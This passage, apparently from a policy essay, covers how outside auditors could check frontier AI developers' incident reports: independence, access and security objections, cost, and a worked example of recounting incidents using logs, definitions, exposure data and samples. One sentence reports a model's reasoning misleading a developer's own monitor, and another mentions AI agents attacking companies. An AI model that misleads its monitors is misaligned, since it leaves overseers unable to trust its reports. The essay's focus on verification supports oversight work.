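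| Who checks the auditor | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20 percent of readings | No regular back-check | A body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation |
| Who sees the findings | The regulator | The public, when METR publishes a review | The company's board and sometimes regulators, with a summary or redacted version for the public |

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on Anthropic for access. A reviewer who expects to need permission again next year has some reason to soften criticism. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods when people move between auditing and industry, but these don't remove the dependence on developers for access. A regulator could remove it by giving auditors a legal right to the developer's records.

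A regulator could also copy the random assignment of auditors. Only a handful of firms may be able to audit a frontier developer, but the regulator can choose at random even among three. Each assignment could last several years, and a second firm could repeat a small part of the work without warning.

The first Illinois audits will probably reveal more about how common incidents are than about whether they are becoming more or less common. An auditor who arrives in 2028 can compare that year with 2027 only if the developer has kept its 2027 records. Audits limited to safety procedures would also have the weakness that Telle saw in Norway.

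### Objections to giving auditors access

Security is the most serious objection, because every outsider with access to a model or its safeguards is another possible source of a leak. Brundage and colleagues reply that a few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An auditor verifying a trend in incidents also has little need for the most dangerous secrets, such as a model's weights, because logs and definitions would be enough for most of the work.

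Developers can also object that the records contain trade secrets, but companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. These precedents don't fully address users' privacy, since a financial auditor doesn't normally read customers' conversations about their health. An AI auditor could reduce the intrusion by reading a random sample with the names removed.

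Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarize information that is too sensitive to share. When these summaries serve as evidence, people should check some of them against the originals. Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's own monitors, and an auditor who saw only AI summaries could inherit the same kind of mistake.

The cost is easier to defend. Even if a thorough audit cost $5 million, that would be less than 1 percent of annual revenue for any developer above New York's $500 million threshold, though it could bankrupt a small developer.

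More funding can't immediately produce more qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues list expanding auditing quickly without losing quality among the most urgent problems, and they worry that audits could become box-ticking. They propose accreditation and groups of auditors that pool their expertise. Until there are more auditors, it would make sense for them to check the few claims that matter most instead of reviewing every page of a system card.

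An accurate audit finding may also become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They would combine periodic audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

### The records needed to verify a trend

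An auditor who wants to check a reported fall in incidents needs four kinds of record:

- the raw logs, including complaints, automated alerts and test transcripts, so that the auditor can count the cases again
- every version of the definitions and graders, with the dates on which they changed
- exposure data, such as the number of conversations, or of runs in which an agent could reach the internet
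- a random sample of the cases that staff judged not reportable

An invented example shows why all four matter. A developer reports 200 incidents in the first year and 120 in the second. The history of definitions shows that the developer stopped counting some minor cases, and only 160 of the first year's incidents meet the new definition. The auditor then reads 500 cases from each year that staff had judged not reportable. Under the new definition, 1 percent of the first year's sample and 2 percent of the second year's were reportable.

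| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published incidents | 200 | 120 | −40% |
| Incidents under the new definition | 160 | 120 | −25% |
| Cases judged not reportable | 10,000 | 12,000 | +20% |
| Estimated incidents among them | 100 | 240 | +140% |
| Estimated total | 260 | 360 | +38% |
| Conversations (millions) | 100 | 180 | +80% |
| Estimated incidents per million conversations | 2.6 | 2.0 | −23% |

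An auditor who checked only the definitions would have confirmed a smaller improvement, and one who then checked the sample but not the exposure data would have reported a deterioration. With the exposure data, the best estimate is that the rate fell by 23 percent.

That estimate is still very uncertain because the auditor found only five missed incidents in the first sample and ten in the second. The 95 percent range runs from a fall of about 54 percent to a rise of about 29 percent. Reading 2,000 cases a year would narrow the range to a fall of between 2 and 39 percent, if the auditor found missed incidents at the same rates. A regulator should therefore set the sample size according to how large an improvement it wants to verify.

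Auditors need to be able to trust the developer's records. Each month, a developer could file with the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The regulator would learn nothing about the logs' contents, but an auditor could later confirm that the developer hadn't edited or deleted anything since then. The fingerprint can't reveal events that were never logged, so the auditor would also have to compare the logs with records that the developer doesn't control, such as customers' complaints to regulators or the logs of companies that its AI agents had attacked.
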